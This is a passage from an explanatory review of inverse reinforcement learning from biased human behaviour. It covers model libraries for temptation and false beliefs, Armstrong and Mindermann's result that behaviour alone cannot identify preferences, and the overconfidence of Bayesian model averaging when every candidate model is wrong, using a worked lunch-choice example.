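Learning the planner improved results on average, and helped most with noisy Naive and Sophisticated demonstrators. For the noisy Naive demonstrator, learning from known rewards scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann assumption. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the neural planner's inaccuracy far outweighed this benefit. They cite the noise-free optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%.

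The results for the other demonstrators only partly support that conclusion. The exact planner also did better with noise-free biased demonstrators, but it fell far behind both learning methods when the demonstrators were noisy. An exact planner that allowed for noise might well have beaten them, but Shah and colleagues did not include one. The data requirements are a more serious obstacle to using the method on people. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the version with known rewards was given the correct reward for 7,000 of them.

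The same experiments show that a method can predict behavior well while inferring the wrong rewards. Shah and colleagues tried training the planner and rewards together from scratch, without starting from an optimal planner. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted moves in new mazes better than any other method, with 72% accuracy, but planning with its inferred rewards achieved only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The exact planner predicted only 26% of moves but achieved 98% of the maximum reward. A researcher studying people could check only the predictions, and so would have picked the method with the far less accurate rewards.

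### What happened in tests with people?

In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, people judged the behavior of a character whose routes the researchers had designed. In one test, after earlier episodes had suggested that the character preferred the vegetarian cafe, 120 people saw either the Naive agent walk into the donut store or the Sophisticated agent take a detour. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

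In a second test, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier episodes. The same three explanations were rated most plausible by the model and the judges, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Temptation scored lower in the model because it explains the routes only if the restaurants' values fall in a narrow range, which lowers its marginal likelihood.

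In the third test, which was about preferences, the character went to the donut store twice and the cafe once. The joint model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the cafe, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Of 50 judges, 54% chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, but it is weak evidence, because 27 people out of 50 is hardly different from a coin toss. They report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, which is closer to one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is the share of judges who chose the cafe and 0.59 is the model's confidence in that answer. Above all, the judges and the model might share a mistaken theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

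Ghosal and colleagues had seven people steer through their colored grid with slippery controls and also compare pairs of routes. Each person worked with five assigned reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four and tested inference on the fifth. The fitted β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost optimally. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which kind of question to ask, because β also affects that choice. Comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable. The study is small, and it tests one adjustable model rather than a library of models.

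Brooks and Szafir came closer to testing a library. They gave participants a goal, told them how the virtual robot in their way would move, and checked that they had understood, so the true goal and the true mental model were both known. When given the goal, the method identified the mental model in 45.2% of trials for the 92 test participants, compared with 25% by chance. Most errors were mix-ups between robots that were safe to pass closely, such as one standing still and one heading for a fixed place, or between the two that were not safe to pass closely.

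When the goal was unknown, averaging over the four mental models did about as well as assuming that everyone treated the robot as a stationary obstacle. The single model did slightly better early in each walk and the average did slightly better later, but the differences were not significant. This is probably because beliefs about the robot affected how widely people walked around it more than which goal they walked toward. Averaging can change the inferred reward only if the same behavior implies different rewards under different models, as three pastries do under the steady and tempted models.

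### Using many demonstrators to correct one another

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) introduced a method called IRLEED in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. It assumes that all demonstrators share a true reward r, but that demonstrator i acts on a distorted version r + εᵢ, with reliability βᵢ. IRLEED uses maximum likelihood to find single best estimates of r, every εᵢ and every βᵢ, rather than a posterior over them. More reliable demonstrators have more influence on the estimate of r.

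In gridworlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies earned on average 30.3% more than those from maximum causal entropy IRL, which treated all the data as coming from one expert. The human data come from two Atari games, where Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled people with play by a trained program. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Q\*bert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the same algorithm without separate terms for each source. These scores measure how well the learned policy plays, not whether the method recovered what the players wanted. The human recordings also differed from the simulated ones in color and timing, so some of the gain may come from correcting for those differences rather than for human error.

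Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward, because adding any amount to r and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves each r + εᵢ unchanged and fits the data equally well. In their more general version, a penalty on large distortions makes the method less likely to attribute everything to individual differences, but it also pushes any distortion that all the demonstrators share into r. For example, if everyone in an office gives in to pastry when it is in front of them, the estimated r will tend to include a liking for pastry.

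### Has anyone compared a full library with the best single model on people?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a library of several distinct biases with the best single model on human data. Among the closest recent work, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with discounting, limited planning, imprecise choice, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional random lapses, but its demonstrators are language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studies people but focuses on one kind of limitation, how far ahead they look.

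*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses real traffic scenes to study how drivers' decisions are biased by their attention. But the drivers are simulated, and the method assumes their reward is known. The paper leaves joint inference of rewards and attentional biases to future work.

*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) compares behavioral models on human data and gives a reason to be careful about the biases found this way. Psychologists often fit people's choices with a model in which an estimate moves toward each new outcome by a constant fraction of the difference, called the learning rate. These fits suggest that people learn more from good news and from outcomes that confirm their choices. But the same two biases appeared when the data came from a simulated learner that followed Bayes' rule and had neither. An unbiased Bayesian learner adjusts its estimates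 less and less as evidence accumulates, and fitting a model with only constant learning rates can make that decline look like bias. Inference with a library of only constant-rate models could produce the same error, however many biases the library included.

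## Can behavior alone separate a person's biases from what the person wants?

Adding models to a library can prevent errors like the one in *Bias or Optimality?*, but a larger library can also contain several explanations that fit the behavior equally well but imply different rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this always happens when the library is unrestricted. Even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation is then compatible with any reward.

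### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the *planner* p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's biases. It serves as a behavioral model, except that its policies are deterministic. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, to set aside the problem of small samples.

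Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs π for every reward function.

The lunch example shows how different the compatible pairs can be. Suppose a diner always chooses pastry when ordering on the spot and salad when ordering in advance. All five explanations below predict this behavior exactly. The last two columns show what an assistant would order if it accepted each explanation and tried to maximize its reward.

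| Planner | Reward | Order on the spot | Order in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to pastry within reach, otherwise takes what they like | Salad is better | Salad | Salad |
| The same planner with its response to rewards reversed | Pastry is better | Pastry | Pastry |
| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward | Always zero | Either | Either |
| Rational | 1 for doing what the diner does, 0 otherwise | Pastry | Salad |
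| Anti-rational: always takes the worst option | −1 for doing what the diner does, 0 otherwise | Salad | Pastry |

The construction in the second row works for any planner p. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), and the pair (−p, −R) fits the behavior exactly as well as (p, R). The last three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate* pairs. Anyone who knows the policy can write them down without knowing any psychology. The rational diner in the fourth row makes no mistakes, and the anti-rational diner in the fifth makes one at every meal.

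If the first row is true and salad is worth one unit more than pastry, a diner whose assistant believes the second row loses one unit at every lunch, the largest possible loss. The assistant also can't protect itself by finding a policy that does tolerably well under every reward. Suppose its policy gets a total of V under some reward R, and the best and worst possible policies get V_max and V_min. Its regret under R is V_max − V. Under −R all the totals change sign, so its regret is V − V_min. The two regrets add up to V_max − V_min whatever the policy, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the R with the largest V_max − V_min shows that every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The diner's assistant can achieve it by tossing a coin at each lunch.

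### Does a simplicity prior pick out the true pair?

Results of this kind usually disappear once we prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones. The hypothesis that a person does the opposite of what they want sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

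A program that generates the simplest pair compatible with the behavior can also generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input or in a reward that checks whether an action agrees with the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant c longer than the simplest pair. Two negations turn (p, R) into (−p, −R), so the lengths of these two pairs also differ by at most c. Both results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. One could design a language that gives the true pair the code "0", but it would not be a reasonable language.

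Penalizing running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the rational and anti-rational planners. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a hybrid planner that is indifferent in some states and rational in others can still meet this requirement.

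These proofs establish less than the paper's title suggests. Under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of only ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. The bound of c doesn't tell us which pair is shorter. To conclude that the prior would favor a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann need the true pair to be considerably more complex than the simplest one, and they offer this as a conjecture. They give three arguments for it:

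- A realistic planner has to specify the size of each bias in each setting, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
- Judgments about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, so any particular judgment adds information that is not in the behavior.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of separating bias from preference and have not found one.

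None of the three is decisive. Human behavior is very complex, and the shortest program that generates it might use the true planner and reward. Extra information doesn't always require extra length, since a formula can be shorter than a table of some of its values and still determine the values the table leaves out. The result about (−p, −R) is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A simplicity prior might favor the right sign, but nobody has given a reason to expect that.

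### What does this mean for averaging over models?

Compatible pairs of a behavior model and a reward predict the same behavior, so no record of behavior can change their relative odds from the prior. Data can raise or lower the total probability of a group of equivalent pairs, but the prior alone determines how that total is divided among them.

In the extreme case, the data have no effect on the inferred preference. Suppose a library contains −p alongside every planner p, with equal weight, and the prior over rewards treats R and −R alike. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward then leaves the joint posterior unchanged, so R and −R are equally probable after any data. An assistant with this library would always consider a preference for pastry and a preference for salad equally likely. If each reversed planner instead received 1% of the pair's combined weight, the assistant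 could eventually become 99% sure which one the person prefers, but no surer.

Any useful library must therefore exclude some pairs, or make them improbable, for reasons other than how well they fit the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these reasons *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. The steady and tempted library relies on several. One is that tastes stay the same on both occasions, which excludes the fourth and fifth rows of the table. Another is that advance orders usually follow taste in both models, which excludes the second and third rows.

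These assumptions are easy to state, and most people would accept them. A short assumption can single out a very complicated reward, so the complexity of human values does not by itself make the task hopeless. People make similar assumptions whenever they call someone's choice a lapse. People often agree on these judgments, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that they share normative assumptions.

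Recent work replaces the assumption that people are nearly optimal with weaker assumptions of the same kind. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a demonstrator who is still learning how to get what they want. They assume either that the demonstrator's average regret shrinks toward zero or that the demonstrator's policy converges to a Boltzmann-rational one. In each setting, they prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The observer no longer has to interpret early mistakes as preferences, but still has to assume that the demonstrator eventually acts well.

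Observing how a person makes decisions internally might replace some of these assumptions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. Her decision procedure would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. With a human brain, however, someone would first have to establish which signals represent "my chance of winning".

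### How do advance orders expose temptation?

The impossibility result concerns pairs of biases and wants that produce the same behavior in every situation. Someone who prefers salad but gives in to temptation behaves differently from someone who consistently prefers pastry, because both tend to choose pastry on the spot but only the first orders salad in advance. Suppose that after the three pastries, the person orders salad a day ahead on two occasions.

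| Choices so far | P(likes salad), steady model alone | P(likes salad), joint inference | P(tempted), joint inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pastries on the spot | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| The same, plus one salad in advance | 0.012 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus two salads in advance | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Both observers learn the same amount from an advance order, because under either model it matches the person's taste 90% of the time. Each advance salad therefore multiplies the odds in favor of salad by nine. The observers differ in how much weight they gave the pastries. Under the steady model, the pastries favored a taste for pastry by 729 to one, so it takes three advance salads to return to even odds. Under joint inference, they favored it by about seven to one, so a single advance salad outweighs them.

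This works because the library specifies where the bias stops operating, and a critic could dispute that. Suppose a *dutiful* pastry-lover orders salad in advance because it seems proper, but takes pastry 80% of the time when it is there. The tempted salad-lover behaves exactly the same way on both occasions. If we add the dutiful pastry-lover to the library with the same prior weight as the tempted salad-lover, P(likes salad) after two advance salads falls from 0.92 to 0.48. No number of lunches of either kind would distinguish the two. Whether someone's plans or their impulses show what they really want is a normative question, and the original library is built on the assumption that plans do.

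Asking the person may help. If people name their true favorite 80% of the time, whatever their habits, then hearing "I prefer salad" multiplies the odds that the person prefers salad by four, raising the probability from 0.48 to 0.79. But a statement is also behavior, so interpreting it requires its own behavioral model. If dutiful pastry-lovers name salad as often as salad-lovers do, the probability rises only to 0.50. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with question order, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

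### When can beliefs be told apart from preferences?

Economists face the same problem with beliefs. Someone may take a slow bus because they like it or because they don't know about the train. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model omits.

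Behavior alone provides too little information to determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. With two states and two actions, a policy consists of two numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. But there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about what each action leads to, and the discount factor. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the assumptions economists use to reduce the number of unknowns. Under *rational expectations*, people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the analyst can estimate separately. Analysts often treat the discount factor as known too, and may fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, for instance by assuming that a reader gets zero reward for abandoning a serialized story. With beliefs, the discount factor and the anchor rewards fixed, the analyst can recover all the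 other rewards from the policy. If an anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even when the model reproduces behavior perfectly.

Rational expectations is effectively a normative assumption, because it rules out false beliefs in advance. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who walks to a noodle shop that is closed. An analyst who assumed rational expectations would have to conclude that this person likes walking to closed shops.

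When analysts know what a person wants, they can use the person's behavior to infer biases or beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game they are serving, and economists have used this assumption to infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. A task with a known reward could also show whether our diner gives in to temptation. If the assistant were certain that they do, one salad ordered in advance after the three pastries would give P(likes salad) = 0.84 instead of 0.55. The assistant would have to assume that the diner behaves the same way in both tasks, as Shah and colleagues did when they trained a planner on known rewards. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a planner can be any function from rewards to behavior, so its response to one reward doesn't limit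 its response to another.

### Do more environments help?

Observing a person under different transition functions removes one kind of ambiguity, but only if the behavioral model is already right. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) assumes the maximum causal entropy model and a known discount factor. Even then, a family of rewards fits any given policy, and one of them is always the logarithm of the policy itself. A person with that reward is a noisy version of the rational diner who wants exactly what they do. For a tempted salad-lover with the usual probabilities, the reward treats the temptation as a taste, making pastry better by ln 4, or 1.39, on the spot and salad better by ln 9, or 2.20, in advance.

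Van der Laan and colleagues show that, when the causal-entropy model is true, this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment, because switching to another reward in the family adds the same constant to the value of every policy. In a new environment, however, rewards from the same family can predict different behavior. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observing the person under two sufficiently different transition functions narrows the family to rewards that differ only by a constant. Observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factor as well as the reward.

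*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a procedure for choosing which environments to collect demonstrations in. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment where they should add the most new information. The loss from planning with the estimated reward in any of those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

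The analysis assumes that the expert is optimal, with a known level of randomness. For any other expert, the error bound gains a term proportional to the expert's suboptimality, and a better choice of environments does not remove it. No set of environments can rule out the pair (−p, −R) either, because it produces the same behavior as (p, R) in all of them. The lunch assistant can learn about temptation from a change of setting only because its library contains a model in which temptation depends on having the pastry within reach.

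## What happens when none of the candidate models is right?

The person ordering lunch may choose pastry for a reason that none of the assistant's models includes. Suppose they like salad but wrongly believe that the salad bar is closed, so they choose pastry 95% of the time, both on the spot and in advance. The assistant considers only the steady and tempted models, and it sees three pastries chosen on the spot and two ordered in advance. Using the steady model alone, it gives a probability of 0.00002 that this person likes salad. Joint inference gives 0.0017, which is a hundred times higher but still badly wrong. The advance orders, which were so useful for detecting temptation, make the inference worse here. They lower the probability from 0.12 to 0.0017 because, under both models, a salad-lover orders pastry in advance only by mistake.

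Statisticians call a problem *M-closed* if the true model is in the library and *M-open* if it is not. Yao and colleagues add an intermediate case, *M-complete*, in which a true model exists but the analyst works with simpler ones for convenience. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems in which nobody can even conceive of a true model. Inference about people is almost always M-open in the ordinary sense, since nobody thinks that two formulas fully describe how people choose lunch. This makes the prior over models harder to interpret, because if no one believes that any of the models is true, a prior of 0.2 on temptation can't be a degree of belief in it. Le and Clarke suggest reading such a number as the weight we would give that model as a predictor before seeing any data.

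### Where does the weight go as data accumulate?

Each new choice changes the log-odds between two explanations by the log ratio of the probabilities they gave that choice. Over many choices, the average change approaches the difference between the explanations' KL divergences from the person's real behavior. After n choices, the odds in favor of the closer explanation have grown by a factor of roughly exp(n × difference), and its probability approaches 1. This is desirable in an M-closed problem, because the true explanation has a divergence of zero. In an M-open problem, Bayesian averaging still puts all its weight on the closest wrong model, so it becomes a method of model selection.

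The table shows how far each pair in the library is from the person who thinks the salad bar is closed.

| Pair | Divergence per lunch, on the spot | Divergence per lunch, in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Likes pastry, steady | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Likes pastry, tempted | 0 | 0.017 |
| Likes salad, tempted | 0.094 | 1.99 |
| Likes salad, steady | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Of the candidate models, the tempted pastry-lover comes closest to matching the person's behavior. It starts with a quarter of the steady pastry-lover's prior weight and catches up after about 83 on-the-spot lunches. With enough data, the assistant becomes certain that the person likes pastry and is prone to temptation, and both conclusions are false. The log-loss guarantee still holds, but it covers only the forecasts.

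The model closest in behavior may also imply a worse reward than one that is further away. For example, a different salad-lover, observed only on the spot, might give in to pastry 87% of the time instead of the 80% in the tempted model. The tempted model's divergence from this person's behavior is 0.017, while that of the steady pastry-lover, who takes pastry 90% of the time, is only 0.005. Averaging therefore eventually settles on the steady pastry-lover, even though the person prefers salad, as in the tempted model.

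### How overconfident do the weights become?

When the salad-lover takes pastry about 85.5% of the time, neither explanation gains on the other on average. But the log-odds still move like a random walk, and they tend to get farther from zero as the number of lunches grows. After 1,000 lunches, an assistant that started from even odds has about a 60% chance of being more than 99% sure of one taste or the other, and luck determines which.

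Something similar happens with real data. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) reexamined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had received a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times to imitate how data sets vary. In 35% of the resampled data sets, one version received a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. They also reanalyzed brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The original analysis had left no doubt about which region the sound signal entered, but a noticeable share of the resampled data sets gave conclusive evidence for a different region.

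To find out why, Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log-odds between two linear regression models vary from sample to sample. The variation is large when the models' best approximations to the truth are far apart, when each is flexible in ways the other isn't, and when both assume less noise than the data contain. Their formulas cover only regression, but the first condition matters for IRL because a library of a few distinct biases consists of widely separated models. Oelrich and colleagues see less danger in a family of models joined by a continuous parameter. Letting the strength of temptation vary would put the 87% salad-lover back in the library, but it would not help with the closed salad bar.

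Evolutionary biologists have encountered this problem when choosing between family trees that are nearly equally wrong. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes the method's confidence as growing faster than its accuracy. When one model receives all the weight, an analyst can no longer see how much the models disagreed. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, cites work on capital punishment in which the estimated effect of an execution ranged from 63.6 lives lost to 20.9 lives saved, depending on the model.

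### Can we choose better weights?

*Stacking* drops the idea that a weight is the probability that a model is true. It picks the weights that would have predicted the data best. The analyst leaves out one observation at a time, asks each model to predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights wₖ that maximize

(1/n) Σ log Σ wₖ p(yᵢ | all the other data, Mₖ),

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over models. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1. Since stacking scores the combination rather than each model separately, it can keep several models for good.

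For the salad-lover who chooses pastry 87% of the time, the steady model, given enough data, predicts pastry with probability 0.90, and the tempted model predicts it with probability 0.80. Stacking gives the models weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the combined forecast is exactly 0.87. Bayesian averaging would drop the tempted model and keep predicting 0.90, however much more data we collected.

But the weight of 0.7 is not the probability that the person likes pastry. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, explain that a stacking weight estimates the probability that a new data point comes from a given model, while a Bayesian weight is the probability that the whole data set does. 30% of lunches can look like those of a tempted salad-lover, but a fixed taste for salad can't be present at only 30% of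 them. Le and Clarke prove that, when a true model exists but nobody can write it down, stacking weights minimize expected loss as the data grow. That loss measures errors in predicting observations, and rewards aren't observed, so the proof doesn't show that stacking weights minimize errors in inferring rewards.

For the person who thinks the salad bar is closed, stacking on the five pastries puts all its weight on the tempted model, which gives a probability of 0.007 for a taste for salad. The steady model gives 0.00002, and any weighted average of the two lies between them, so no other weights could give a higher probability. Reweighting can help when a model with little weight is right, but here both models give nearly all their probability to the same wrong answer.

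*Tempering* reduces the influence of the data without changing the models. It raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so that η = 0.5 makes ten choices count as five. The table compares its effect on the five pastries and on a record that the library handles well, three pastries chosen on the spot followed by two salads chosen in advance.

| Power η | P(likes salad), five pastries | P(likes salad), three pastries and two advance salads |
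|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.0017 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Tempering makes the assistant less sure of everything, including what it has right. A fixed η also only delays the collapse, because the log-odds still grow in proportion to the number of choices. To prevent the collapse permanently, η would have to shrink as data arrive, and then the assistant would never learn much from anyone.

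Oelrich and colleagues mention another way to soften the weights, called bagging, which averages the posteriors from many resampled data sets. This would help in the near-tie, where different samples favor different tastes. It does nothing for the five pastries, because redrawing three on-the-spot lunches and two advance orders from that record always gives the same five pastries.

### Can the assistant notice that something is missing?

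Even if better weights can't supply the missing explanation, the assistant might be able to detect that it is missing. In a *predictive check*, an analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. A large difference suggests that the model is wrong. Such checks can catch errors that other tests miss. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* reports an example from an analysis of horsefly evolution. The parameter estimates passed their calibration tests, but the simulated family trees had visibly different branch lengths from the inferred ones, which exposed a fault in the model of how trees grow.

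The lunch assistant would find nothing wrong. If it simulates five lunches from its joint posterior, 61% of the time it gets five pastries, which is what it observed. The person orders pastry in advance 95% of the time, while both models predict 90% for a pastry-lover, but detecting that difference would take around 140 advance orders. Even then, the check would show only that the person takes pastry too reliably. The obvious repair is to raise β from 2.2 to 2.94, so that a steady pastry-lover takes pastry 95% of the time on both occasions. Every later check would then pass, and the assistant would be even more confident that the person likes pastry.

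When every candidate model is wrong, a good fit is more dangerous than a bad one, because a bad fit gives the user some reason to distrust the result. If a wrong explanation fits well, the data raise the assistant's confidence in it without exposing the error. Predictive checks don't expose it either, because they test the predicted behavior and the mistake is in the inferred reward.

### When is a low β a warning?

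*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to detect when none of the robot's candidate rewards explains a person's behavior. The robot infers β jointly with the reward. If the behavior looks almost random under every candidate reward, the most probable β will be low for all of them, and the robot can then stop and ask, or disregard the input. The method needs rewards of a fixed overall size, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves the predicted behavior unchanged.

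In one example, a robot arm carried a cup to a table. Its candidate rewards covered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot inferred the right reward with the highest available β after a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, and with a somewhat lower β after a real person's slightly clumsy demonstration of the same task. When a demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the candidate rewards covered, the posterior spread over all the rewards at the lowest values of β.

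The robot can also use β to judge a push in the middle of a task. It compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about. If the person used much more, the robot estimates a low β. In another example, a person pushed the arm to keep a coffee cup upright, but the robot knew only about distance from the table. A robot with a fixed β misread the pushes as information about the table and began to move erratically, while one that estimated β mostly ignored them.

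The same check would reveal the model's error for one of our two salad-lovers. Suppose the assistant has only the steady model, with β unknown, and sees a tempted salad-lover make equal numbers of on-the-spot and advance choices. The person takes pastry 45% of the time overall, so the best-fitting β is only 0.20, and the assistant has good reason to suspect that its model is missing something. For the person who thinks the salad bar is closed, the best-fitting β is 2.94, which is higher than the assistant assumed, so it would take the behavior as especially clear evidence of a taste for pastry.

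Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses while one of those hypotheses still explains the behavior fairly well. The robot will then mistake the misfit for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses becomes more expressive. They propose gathering much more input, of varied kinds, so that eventually no single hypothesis can explain it all.

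### A perfect fit to the wrong reward

The correct explanation can be missing from the candidate models even when the person is rational and has true beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an observer who mistakes a person's means for their ends. In the opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

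A common way of learning rewards is to have people choose between two short clips of behavior. The standard model assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also add the *value* of each clip's final state, meaning the reward they expect from there on. They prove that the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, provided that each comparison involves two possible next steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and data are unlimited. This reward reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, so neither a predictive check nor a fitted β could reveal the error.

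Acting on the learned reward can be disastrous. In their main example, an agent moves between three states. From a *common state*, each attempt to reach an *instrumental goal* succeeds with a small probability ε. Once there, the agent can stay or move to a *terminal goal*, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values in one of their illustrations, the rewards are as follows, with the learned reward shifted so that it is zero in the common state.

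| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

An agent that keeps circling the loop earns 1.12 per step in true reward, the best possible average. Under the learned reward, the loop is worth 2.1 per step and staying at the instrumental goal 16.8. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stops at the instrumental goal and earns a true reward of −1 per step forever, the worst possible average.

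A much smaller error can have the same effect when the terminal goal is harder to reach again. If ε is 1/100 and the only error is scoring the instrumental goal at 1 instead of −1, the loop earns 0.21 per step under the learned reward, while staying put earns 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing value into reward leads to the worst outcome in this example if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

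They have no comparable theorem for realistic environments, where their evidence is mostly suggestive. They point to an earlier experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that repeatedly has patients resist a compulsion for a minute but never builds up to the longer periods that would cure them.

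The usual libraries of models would not prevent this mistake. Their models differ in how noisily, short-sightedly or optimistically people pursue rewards, and the person in this example has none of those faults. If people in every model choose between clips by comparing the rewards inside them, averaging over the models does not correct the misreading. Adding the right model may not be enough either, because someone who wants the means and someone who wants the end and plans ahead would make identical choices in one-step comparisons. Longer clips could distinguish the two, because the learned reward is then no longer exactly the value function.

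### Does a bigger library solve the problem?

For the diner, the direct remedy is to add a model of someone who thinks the salad bar is closed. Under this model, people of either taste take pastry 95% of the time because they believe there is nothing else. If the new model gets a prior of 0.1, with both tastes equally likely under it, then P(likes salad) after the five pastries rises from 0.0017 to 0.11. With a prior of 0.01, it rises only to 0.014. Observing more pastry choices would slowly raise the probability toward 0.5 but no higher. This is reasonable because taking pastry reveals nothing about a person's taste if they see no alternative.

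Someone still has to think of the new model. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) let the person teach the robot a missing feature. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for *feature traces*. For example, the person starts with the robot's hand above a laptop and guides it away until the distance feels safe. A neural network learns the new feature from a few such movements, and the robot adds it to its reward function. This expands the set of possible rewards but not the set of behavioral models. The robot also asks for traces only when β is low, so the assistant would never ask the diner, whose β is high.

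A language model could propose candidates without waiting for a misfit, and it might well come up with an explanation like "thinks the salad bar is closed". The same weighting problem then arises with many more candidates. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write 250 candidate programs for each of three tasks, predicting counties' annual losses from hurricanes, from floods and from wildfires. After discarding duplicates and programs that did not run, they fitted the rest to 20 counties. In every task, Bayesian averaging put between 0.998 and 1.000 of the weight on a single program. A version of stacking divided nearly all of the weight between two programs.

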